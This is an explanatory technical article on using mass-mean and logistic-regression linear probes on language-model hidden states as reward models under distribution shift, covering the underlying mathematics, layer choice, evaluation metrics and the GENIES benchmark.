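# Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes as reward models under distribution shift

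## What is a linear probe, and how can it serve as a reward model?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input. For a language model, the probe consists of one direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number in the model's internal state. The probe uses these weights to turn that state into a single score. Researchers use probes mostly to find out what information a model holds at a given stage of its processing. If a probe's direction separates good answers from bad ones, its scores can also rank answers. The probe then serves as a reward model, which scores responses so that people or training software can prefer the better ones. Developers use reward models to train language models on human feedback and to assess a finished model's answers.

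Two simple methods can find the direction. The mass-mean method subtracts the average internal state for bad answers from the average for good answers. Logistic regression is trained to predict the labels from the same states. Each method produces one list of weights. The two lists can perform similarly on answers that resemble the training examples but differently on harder problems, other topics or other wordings.

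### From hidden state to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the small model used in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Because each state draws on the preceding text as well as its own token, the state at the last token of an answer can carry information about the whole question and answer. To write text, the model converts states from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. A probe skips that step and reads a hidden state directly.

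Write $h$ for the hidden state and $w$ for the direction. The score is their dot product:

$$s = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

With $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and $w = (1, -1, 0.5)$, the score is $2 - 1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. A state further along the direction $w$ gets a higher score. Adding a threshold turns the probe into a yes-or-no classifier, and the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as a probability. Neither step changes the order of the underlying scores.

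Fitting a probe also requires choosing a token and a layer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) located useful tokens by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, copied in hidden states from a run with Toronto in Chicago's place, and recorded how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE". States above the city name had an effect, as expected, and so did states above the statement's final word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these later states represent the truth of the whole statement, and fitted their probes above the full stop. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the pattern held for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish vocabulary.

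Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found that probes on middle layers tend to generalize to new data better than probes on late layers, and that early layers give little signal. They therefore use the earliest layer whose margin over chance on familiar data reaches 95% of the best layer's margin. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that middle layers best predict whether a statement is true in small models such as Llama-3-8B. *LUMOS* (2026) simply keeps the layer that does best on a development set. The choice of layer affects any comparison of probes, since one method can look better only because it used a better layer.

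### Ranking two responses

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. To rank responses A and B to the same prompt, one runs the model on the prompt followed by A, then on the prompt followed by B, and reads a hidden state from each run, often at the last token. A ranks first when the projected difference is positive:

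$$w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B = w \cdot (h_A - h_B) > 0$$

Scoring each response and subtracting the scores gives the same result as subtracting the states and scoring the difference. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used a rule of this kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* when they tested mass-mean directions as reward models.

Subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common, which can include much of the information about the prompt and its topic. It also removes any constant that the probe adds to every score. It does not remove features on which the responses differ, such as length or tone. These are nuisance features, meaning features that hidden states encode but that are distinct from the quality the probe is meant to measure. If the probe's direction has a component along one of them, a response can score higher just because it is longer or more formal.

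Kirin trained two logistic-regression probes on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two assistant replies. One probe was trained on the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected replies, the other on single replies labeled "chosen" or "rejected". On 8,000 held-out pairs, the first picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and the second 60.8%, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Always picking the longer reply gave 51.8%. This suggests that the hidden states of this one small model encode some information about preference beyond length, but a linear probe recovers it only weakly. The similar accuracies also fit the algebra, since both probes score each reply separately and differ only in training. Because they score replies separately, neither can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

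Some practical details can spoil such a test. If every training example is a chosen state minus a rejected state, all the examples have the same label, and a classifier with a constant term can succeed by always predicting that label. To prevent this, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) adds a sign-flipped copy of each difference with the opposite label, while Kirin drops the constant term. An earlier version of Kirin's experiment also cut long conversations at the end, where the replies were. This left 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical, so no probe could rank them.

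### How a standard reward model differs

A standard reward model ends in the same operation. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write its reward for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ as $r(x, y) = u \cdot h$, where $u$ is a trained output head, again a list of weights. Clymer and colleagues built theirs from LLaMA-30B by removing the layer that predicts the next token and putting a randomly initialised layer with a single output in its place. Training usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one preference pair is

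$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

with $y^+$ the chosen and $y^-$ the rejected response. The loss shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin.

A linear probe differs from a standard reward model in how much of the network is trained. Developers of standard reward models often update the network below the head as well, either in full or through small added matrices (a method called LoRA), which changes the hidden states to suit the task. A probe leaves the model frozen and fits only the direction. A standard reward model is therefore a linear probe if only its head is trained, and its loss is that of a logistic regression on differences between hidden states. Razin and colleagues assume a frozen network in their theory and cite earlier work in which such reward models performed competitively.

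Comparing a mass-mean direction with a fine-tuned reward model changes both the method for finding the direction and the hidden states it is applied to. The result therefore doesn't show whether a mass-mean direction beats a logistic-regression probe on the same frozen states.

A probe on a frozen model's hidden states can compete with fine-tuning. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two candidate texts into one prompt and completed it once with "1" and once with "2" as the better choice. They then fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two hidden states at the answer token. On text quality and common-sense reasoning, these probes matched human labels better than Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples to give the verdict as text. The researchers expect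 fine-tuning to overtake the probes once labels are plentiful.

### Why transfer matters

People can label some problems reliably and others hardly at all. Most adults can judge a response to a request for a healthy grocery list. Clymer and colleagues contrast that with an instruction to make sweeping advances in AI safety research, where even experts might struggle to evaluate the result. One approach is to fit the reward model only on examples that people can check and hope that it also scores the others well. The source data are the labelled examples used to fit the probe, and the target data are the examples it must then score. A distribution shift is a difference between the two.

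Experimenters cannot measure a probe's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer, so they choose target data with known labels and use those labels only to grade the probe, not to fit it. Clymer and colleagues call such tests analogies and compare them to wind tunnels for aircraft parts. But a probe that generalizes well from school to university mathematics might still fail on problems beyond any human expert.

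Shifts in difficulty are the closest to the practical worry. Mallen and colleagues, for instance, ask models whether a stated sum is right and measure difficulty by the size of the smaller number being added. They fit a probe on the easiest quarter of the examples and test it on the hardest quarter. Clymer and colleagues test a shift in topic, with Python programming as source data and questions on US history as target data.

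Framing is the way a question or statement is presented, as distinct from its subject, and includes templates, personas, negation and stated user beliefs. Marks and Tegmark have one dataset of statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and another with "not" inserted. The geography is the same in both, but the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 in the plain statements and at −0.63 in the negated ones. The correlation turns negative because "France" is a likely next word after "Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe whose direction tracked probable text would therefore seem to track truth on the plain statements but would rank many of the negated ones backwards. Probability is a spurious cue in this case, meaning a nuisance feature that tends to agree with the label in the source data but not in the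 target data.

Experiments can also combine shifts. In their most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues fit probes on easy questions in a context where the model answers truthfully. They then apply the probes to hard questions under a persona for which they had trained the model to make systematic errors.

### Pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Pairwise accuracy, the measure behind Kirin's 61.5%, is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so a probe that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

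Studies of truth and correctness often label single statements or answers rather than pairs, and many report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, an interpretation that *Machine Learning Techniques for Classifying the Mutagenic Origins of Point Mutations*, a genetics paper, also uses. A perfect ranking gets 1, chance gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. AUROC is useful under distribution shift because it needs no threshold. If all scores rise by the same amount on the target data, the old threshold misclassifies examples, but the ranking doesn't change.

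Pairwise accuracy and AUROC can disagree. Suppose the good and bad answers to one question score 5 and 4, and those to another score 2 and 1. The good answer scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 1. AUROC also compares answers across questions, and the good answer that scores 2 ranks below the bad answer that scores 4. Only three of the four comparisons are correct, so AUROC is 0.75. A probe whose scores depend heavily on the question can therefore have a mediocre AUROC and still rank answers to the same question well, which is what a reward model has to do. Kirin's single-reply probe was right on only 54.9% of replies judged one at a time, compared with 60.8% of pairs.

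### Truth, correctness and instruction-following

What a probe measures depends on its labels. Marks and Tegmark define truth narrowly, as the factual truth or falsehood of a declarative statement. A question followed by the answer "France" has no truth value in that sense, though the answer can be correct for that question. *LUMOS*, for example, attaches one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and reads the hidden state at the last token.

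Some correctness probes cannot rank responses to the same prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits probes to hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model writes a response, to predict whether the model will succeed. These states are the same whichever response follows, so a probe gives every response to that prompt the same score.

A reward model for general use needs a different target. Clymer and colleagues choose instruction-following, which they define as how reliably a system avoids egregious violations of its instructions on any commonsense reading of them. For an ordinary factual question, this is the same as correctness. The two differ when the instruction is to answer incorrectly, as in an example from Marks and Tegmark where the response places Paris in Egypt. A truth direction should score that response low because it is false, while a reward model for instruction-following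 should score it high because it complies. In another example, from Clymer and colleagues, a prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Both "dog" and "Dog" are correct, so scoring for correctness would not favor the lowercase answer that the prompt requires.

Most direct comparisons between mass-mean and logistic-regression probes concern truth or correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Maiya and colleagues tested probes on LLMBar, an instruction-following dataset, but did not include a mass-mean probe. They fitted a logistic regression and an unsupervised probe on the dataset's ordinary examples, then applied both to examples designed to mislead automated judges. With Llama 3.1 70B, both probes lost accuracy, but they lost less than the same model did when prompted for a verdict, except in one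 group of misleading examples.

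## How are the mass-mean and logistic-regression directions computed, and how are they related?

Both methods use a hidden state $h_i$ for each example, read at one layer and one token, and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The mass-mean direction is the mean hidden state of the good answers minus the mean hidden state of the bad ones. Logistic regression finds its direction by optimization, and the result depends on a penalty that the researcher sets. A third method corrects the mass-mean direction for the way hidden states vary within each class, and this correction accounts for much of the difference between the mass-mean and logistic-regression directions.

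### The mass-mean direction

Average the hidden states of the $n_+$ positive examples, average those of the $n_-$ negative examples, and subtract:

$$\mu_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i, \qquad \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i, \qquad \delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The vector $\delta$ is the mass-mean direction. It has no hyperparameters to tune apart from the layer and token. Every example in a class counts equally, however easy or hard it is to classify, and the spread of the states around their class mean does not affect $\delta$.

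Ignoring the spread can reduce accuracy. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and $\delta = (2, 0)$, so good and bad answers differ on average only in the first number. Suppose also that a nuisance feature moves the states of both classes along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, raising or lowering both numbers together. The mass-mean score uses only the first number, so it includes the nuisance feature's full effect. Subtracting part of the second number would cancel most of that effect.

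Marks and Tegmark draw the same geometry, with truth as the quality and a second, unrelated feature whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. The mass-mean direction recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the second feature. They consider this tilt a drawback for finding the truth direction, although the tilted direction classifies such data better.

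### Logistic regression with an L2 penalty

Logistic regression models the probability that an example is positive as $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, where $b$ is a constant called the intercept. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$J(w, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of $w$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Many software packages take an inverse strength $C$ instead, with $\alpha = 1/(nC)$, so the same $C$ means a weaker penalty per example on a larger dataset.

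No formula gives the minimum directly. The software starts from some weights, often zero, and repeatedly moves them in a direction that lowers $J$. For the simplest such method, gradient descent, that direction is

$$-\nabla_w J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,h_i - \alpha w$$

Each example therefore moves the weights along its own hidden state, in proportion to its current error $y_i - p_i$. An example that the probe already classifies correctly and with confidence barely changes the weights, so the hard examples have the most influence on the final direction.

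### The covariance-corrected direction

To correct for the spread, subtract from every hidden state the mean of its own class, compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of what remains, and multiply the mass-mean direction by its inverse:

$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark use LDA when they test a probe on the dataset they fitted it to, and use the plain $\delta$ for all other datasets.

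The inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class differ widely. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measure a direction by its signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the typical spread within a class:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

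A textbook proof shows that no direction has a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) than $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If the scores within each class are normally distributed, AUROC equals $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a higher SNR always means a higher AUROC.

In the two-number example, let the nuisance feature have variance 4 and add independent noise of variance 1 to each number. Then

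$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (5, -4)$$

The corrected direction subtracts four fifths of the second number from the first. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.89 to 1.49 and AUROC from 0.74 to 0.85. The correction would not change the direction if $\Sigma$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, with equal and uncorrelated variation in all directions. More generally, the two directions agree whenever $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma$ changes only its length.

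### When logistic regression gives the mass-mean direction

Suppose that the classes have equal size and that logistic regression starts from $w = 0$ and $b = 0$. Every predicted probability is then one half, so every positive example has an error of $+\tfrac12$ and every negative example an error of $-\tfrac12$. The penalty term is zero. The first gradient step points along

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \tfrac12\big)h_i = \tfrac14(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \tfrac14\,\delta$$

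After one gradient step, a logistic-regression probe therefore has the same direction as a mass-mean probe. From the second step on, the errors differ between examples and the direction begins to change.

With classes of unequal size, the same step also contains part of the overall mean of the data. Setting the intercept to $b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ first, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, removes this part. The step is then $\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$, which again points along the mean difference.

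A heavy penalty keeps the weights near this starting direction. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\alpha w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

When $\alpha$ is very large, $w$ is very short, so with balanced data every $p_i$ is close to one half. The right-hand side is then close to $\tfrac14\delta$, and $w \approx \delta/(4\alpha)$. As the penalty grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero and its direction approaches the mass-mean direction.

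For some data, this is the best possible outcome. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies two Gaussian classes whose noise has the same size in all directions. When the classes are equal in size, the test error of logistic regression falls as the penalty grows, until it reaches the lowest error that any method could achieve from the same data. When the classes are unequal, a very heavy penalty leads the classifier to assign every example to the larger class, because the penalty shrinks $w$ but not the intercept, which ends up deciding every case. This failure would not matter for ranking responses, where the intercept cancels. Mignacco and colleagues also show that simple averaging with a tuned intercept is optimal for any class sizes in this setting.

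The result depends on the noise being evenly spread. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studies a similar method, least-squares classification with an L2 penalty. When variance is spread fairly evenly across directions, a heavier penalty always helps and averaging is again best. When one direction has much more variance than the rest, averaging is no longer optimal, and in some cases using no penalty works best.

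### What happens without a penalty

Without a penalty, the outcome depends on whether the data are linearly separable, meaning that some direction and threshold classify every training example correctly. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) distinguishes two regimes. If the loss has a finite minimum, gradient descent converges to it. If the data are separable, there is no finite minimum, because doubling the length of a separating $w$ makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The weights then keep growing without bound while their direction converges.

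Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction that is. Write $z_i = 1$ for positive examples and $z_i = -1$ for negative ones, and leave out the intercept. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i\, w \cdot h_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

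This is the maximum-margin separator, the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. It arises because the loss has an exponential tail. For a well-classified example with $m = z_i\, w \cdot h_i$, the error is about $e^{-m}$, so an example with $m = 10$ counts about 22,000 times as much in the gradient as one with $m = 20$. As $w$ grows, the nearest examples, called support vectors, come to determine the direction. The mass-mean direction, by contrast, weights every example in a class equally.

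In practice, training rarely reaches the maximum-margin direction. For almost all datasets, the distance to it shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A probe whose training is stopped early can therefore still point partly along the mean difference. Soudry and colleagues add that the result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can converge to a different direction. They credit Rosset and colleagues with showing that an L2 penalty gives the same maximum-margin direction as it shrinks to zero, whatever the optimizer. Mignacco and colleagues found that convergence in this limit is also slow. On separable data, the test error of logistic regression had still not settled when the penalty was as small as $e^{-10}$.

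Training data are often linearly separable because hidden states have so many dimensions. For two balanced classes with random labels, Mignacco and colleagues place the limit of separability at two examples per dimension, a classical result of Thomas Cover. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers could therefore perfectly fit about 8,000 random labels. Real differences between the classes raise the limit, so perfect training accuracy on a few thousand examples is not evidence that a probe has found such a difference.

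### When logistic regression gives the covariance-corrected direction

Assume now that the hidden states of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance $\Sigma$. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a state $h$ is positive:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1 \mid h)}{P(y=0 \mid h)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12 (h-\mu_+)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_+) + \tfrac12 (h-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_-)$$

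Multiplying out, the terms that are quadratic in $h$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. What remains is linear:

$$\big(\Sigma^{-1}\delta\big)\cdot h + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12(\mu_+ + \mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Logistic regression also models the log-odds as $w \cdot h + b$, so with unlimited data and no penalty it finds exactly $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Marks and Tegmark prove a version of this in an appendix.

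The two methods still differ on limited data. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, build on a 1975 analysis by Bradley Efron, who compared how quickly each method's error approaches the minimum as data accumulate. Efron found that logistic regression typically needs about one and a half to two times as many examples as LDA to get equally close to the minimum. LDA needs fewer because it uses the Gaussian shape of the classes, which logistic regression does not assume. The comparison assumes that the Gaussian model is right and that examples far outnumber dimensions, but probes on hidden states often violate both assumptions.

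Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the directions on real hidden states. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated text, and tested each probe on held-out examples from the dataset that it was fitted on. There is thus no distribution shift in these averages:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
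| Mass-mean direction | 0.834 |
| LDA with a stabilized ("shrinkage") covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The covariance correction closes about 73% of the gap between the mass-mean direction and the best logistic regression. Most of logistic regression's advantage here can therefore come from accounting for the spread of the states. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect departures from a Gaussian distribution, which their tests detected in all nine combinations of model and dataset. These departures seem mild along the mean difference, where the observed AUROCs of 0.802 to 0.873 are close to what a Gaussian model predicts. The class means lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart in that direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87 under the formula from Ying and colleagues.

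Lee and colleagues also removed the mean difference from the hidden states, after which a probe fell to chance, at 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mainly a shift in the mean. But when two classes have equal means, the best linear predictor under the usual losses is a constant, by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote. This largely guarantees the drop to chance for any pair of classes, so the drop does not show that the mass-mean direction is a good probe.

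Ying and colleagues also found evidence that trained logistic regressions behave like LDA. They compared probes by a covariance-weighted cosine, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on a given dataset. In three language models, swapping logistic regression for LDA as the reference probe made little difference, but the mass-mean direction was not interchangeable with them.

### A family of directions from LDA to mass-mean

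A single formula connects the corrected and uncorrected directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, add a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ to the covariance before inverting it:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is LDA, if $\Sigma$ is invertible. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ outweighs $\Sigma$, the inverse approaches $I/\lambda$, and the direction approaches that of $\delta$. In the two-number example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(5 + \lambda, -4)$. This is $(5, -4)$ at $\lambda = 0$, $(10, -4)$ at $\lambda = 5$, and $(100, -4)$ at $\lambda = 95$, which is almost the mass-mean direction.

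For intermediate values of $\lambda$, the formula divides the component of the mean difference $\delta$ along each eigenvector of $\Sigma$ by $e_k + \lambda$, where $e_k$ is the variance along that eigenvector. When $e_k$ is far above $\lambda$, the divisor is close to $e_k$, so the correction is nearly complete. Components with variance far below $\lambda$ are all divided by roughly $\lambda$ and so keep nearly their original proportions. A moderate $\lambda$ therefore suppresses the strongest nuisance features without magnifying directions in which the data hardly vary.

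The right size for $\lambda$ depends on the model, so Sadeghi and Becker express it in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. $\tau$ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. In their main tests, on held-out data from the same source, the best values of $\lambda$ were between about $0.3\tau$ and $3\tau$ for both truthfulness and sentiment, giving AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. When they added the directions to hidden states to change the model's behavior, directions closer to the mass-mean direction worked better.

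Penalized logistic regression follows roughly the same path. Take balanced classes, center the data on their overall mean, and let the penalty be heavy enough to keep all scores small. Then $p_i \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\, w \cdot h_i$, and the condition for the minimum becomes

$$(\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}} + 4\alpha I)\,w \approx \delta, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

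Here $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the data together. Its extra term changes only the length of the solution, not its direction, so $w$ points along $w_\lambda$ with $\lambda = 4\alpha$. The approximation gets worse as the penalty weakens and the scores grow. Without a penalty, the path on separable data ends at the maximum-margin direction, which usually differs from the LDA direction.

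### Fewer examples than dimensions

A within-class covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples in two classes can show variation in at most $n - 2$ directions. With 1,000 examples and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the estimate shows no variation in at least 3,098 directions, even though the model's states do vary in them. The matrix then has no inverse, so LDA in its basic form, which requires the inverse, is undefined.

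The family $w_\lambda$ still exists for every positive $\lambda$, but it no longer approaches LDA as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Sadeghi and Becker show that it instead approaches the component of $\delta$ orthogonal to all within-class variation in the sample. Along that direction, all positive training examples have the same score and all negative ones share a different score, so the training data look perfectly separated and free of noise. New examples do vary along it, so the apparent signal-to-noise ratio is an artifact of the small sample.

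Even when the inverse exists, it can be unreliable if examples only slightly outnumber dimensions, because it magnifies directions whose sample variance is too low by chance. Lee and colleagues tried the full correction by whitening the data, which transforms it so that every direction has the same variance, before fitting their penalized logistic regression. AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, below that of the uncorrected mass-mean direction.

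Shrinkage LDA avoids this by mixing the estimated covariance $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, $\tau I$, which gives a member of the same family. Weighting $\tau I$ by $\gamma$ and $\Sigma$ by $1 - \gamma$ is equivalent to choosing $\lambda = \tau\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Lee and colleagues used, estimates a suitable $\gamma$ from the data. A correction that helps on the source data may not help on different target data.

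### What pairing changes

In a set of $m$ preference pairs, let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in pair $i$. One can average the two groups separately or average the differences within pairs. For the mass-mean direction the result is identical:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i^+ - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i^- = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

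This requires each response to count the same number of times on both sides. For example, a chosen response that appears in three pairs must also count three times in the separate average of chosen responses.

For logistic regression the two procedures differ. On pairs it minimizes the average Bradley–Terry loss plus the penalty, without an intercept. To see the effect, split each hidden state into a part $c_i$ that both responses share because they follow the same prompt, half the mean difference, and a remainder of its own:

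$$h_i^{\pm} = c_i \pm \tfrac12\delta + e_i^{\pm}$$

Let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of the shared parts and $\Sigma_e$ that of the remainders, and assume that all the parts are Gaussian and independent of one another. Single responses have within-class covariance $\Sigma_c + \Sigma_e$. In the differences, $c_i$ cancels and only the remainders vary. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression therefore gives

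$$w_{\mathrm{single}} \propto (\Sigma_c + \Sigma_e)^{-1}\delta, \qquad w_{\mathrm{pair}} \propto \Sigma_e^{-1}\delta$$

Training on single responses corrects for variation between prompts, such as topic, even though that variation can't affect a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Training on pairs corrects only for features that differ between the two responses.

Suppose the diagonal nuisance feature in the two-number example is the topic of the prompt. Logistic regression on single responses still gives $(5, -4)$. Pairing removes the topic and leaves noise that is equal in both directions, so logistic regression on pairs gives $(1, 0)$, the same as mass-mean. The direction $(1, 0)$ ranks 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 87% for $(5, -4)$, although its AUROC over all responses is lower, at 0.74 against 0.85. If the nuisance feature is instead response length, pairing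 does not remove it, because length varies between the two responses. Logistic regression on pairs then also gives $(5, -4)$, which ranks 85% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for mass-mean.

Mass-mean can therefore be the better reward model despite its lower AUROC, if most of the interfering variation comes from the prompt. In Kirin's experiment, however, training on pairs instead of single replies made little difference.

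Pairing also makes separability more likely. A direction that separates all chosen responses from all rejected ones also scores each chosen response above its own partner, but the reverse isn't always true. An unpenalized probe trained on pairs can therefore converge to a maximum-margin direction even when the individual responses aren't linearly separable.

### Thresholds, centering and calibration

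The natural threshold for a mass-mean probe is halfway between the average scores of the two classes, at $\delta \cdot (\mu_+ + \mu_-)/2$. LDA computes the same midpoint along its own direction, then subtracts $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of positive examples. This lowers the threshold when positive examples outnumber negative ones. Logistic regression learns its threshold through the intercept.

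Marks and Tegmark instead subtract the mean from their data and use probes without an intercept, which puts the threshold at zero. Centering leaves the mass-mean direction unchanged, because subtracting the same vector from every state cancels in $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. It does affect logistic regression without an intercept, because the boundary must pass through the origin. An intercept is commonly included by appending a constant 1 to every hidden state. Soudry and colleagues point out that this leads to a slightly different maximum-margin solution, because the intercept then counts towards the length of the weight vector, which the margin problem minimizes.

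Under distribution shift, it also matters which dataset's mean is subtracted. If a new topic shifts all hidden states by the same amount, subtracting the target data's mean corrects the threshold without any labels. But this works only if the share of good answers is similar in the training and target data. If the target data contained only good answers, centering would still give about half of them negative scores.

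Many researchers also standardize the data, dividing each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation $s_j$. This does change the mass-mean direction. In the original coordinates, each weight becomes $\delta_j/s_j^2$, which is a covariance correction that ignores correlations. Lee and colleagues standardized the data for all their methods, so their mass-mean result already includes this partial correction. Standardizing would have no effect in the two-number example, where the problem comes entirely from the correlation between the numbers.

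A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are good. The formula $\sigma(\delta \cdot h)$ is generally miscalibrated even on centered source data, because the length of $\delta$ depends on the model's internal scale. If the within-class variance were $\tau$ in every direction, the correct log-odds for centered, balanced data would be $\delta \cdot h/\tau$. The raw formula would then give probabilities much too close to one half when $\tau$ is near 0.01, and near-certainty almost everywhere when $\tau$ is in the thousands.

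Logistic regression fits its scale to the labels, but the penalty distorts it. A heavy penalty pulls all probabilities towards the base rate. If the data are separable, the probabilities of the training examples approach 0 or 1 as the penalty shrinks to zero. Soudry and colleagues note that the loss on held-out data can rise during training even as the direction keeps improving, because the growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. The scale of any of these directions can be corrected by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(as + b)$ matches the labels on a held-out sample. This leaves the ranking unchanged as long as $a$ is positive. For a probe trained on pairs, $\sigma\big(w \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big)$ estimates the probability that people prefer A to B, which can be high even when both responses are bad.

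## What happened when a mass-mean direction was tested as a reward model?

The best-known test of a mass-mean direction as a reward model is GENIES, a benchmark that Clymer and colleagues published in 2023. They compared seven ways of turning one language model into a reward model. A mass-mean method called Mass Mean Shift had the highest average score, but almost all of its lead over fine-tuning came from two of the benchmark's 15 distribution shifts. None of the seven methods was a logistic-regression probe. Researchers have since tested other linear probes as reward models, mostly one kind of direction at a time.

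### The benchmark

Clymer and colleagues assembled 69 distribution shifts between datasets of preference pairs. In "extreme" shifts, the source and target datasets differ in a respect such as topic, difficulty, language or response quality. "Probing" shifts test for a specific failure, such as preferring short responses or responses that pander to the user.

The benchmark keeps 15 of the 69 shifts. The researchers chose them to be diverse and to be cases where ordinary fine-tuning generalizes badly. Because of this selection, other methods can look better on the benchmark, relative to fine-tuning, than they would on all 69 shifts.

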